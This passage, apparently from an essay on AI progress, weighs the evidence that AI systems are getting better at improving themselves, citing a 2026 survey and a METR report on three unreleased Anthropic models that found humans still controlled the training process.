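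There is even less evidence that systems get better at improving themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the field and finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. But no study has established that any system's self-improvement reliably accelerates. Most experiments measure whether a later version does the task better than the first, but don't give both versions the same budget and compare the improvements they find.

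Even Anthropic has completed only a few cycles of self-improvement since AI began to do much of the work. METR's report covers three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. People still controlled the process, and McCandlish summarised METR's finding by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.
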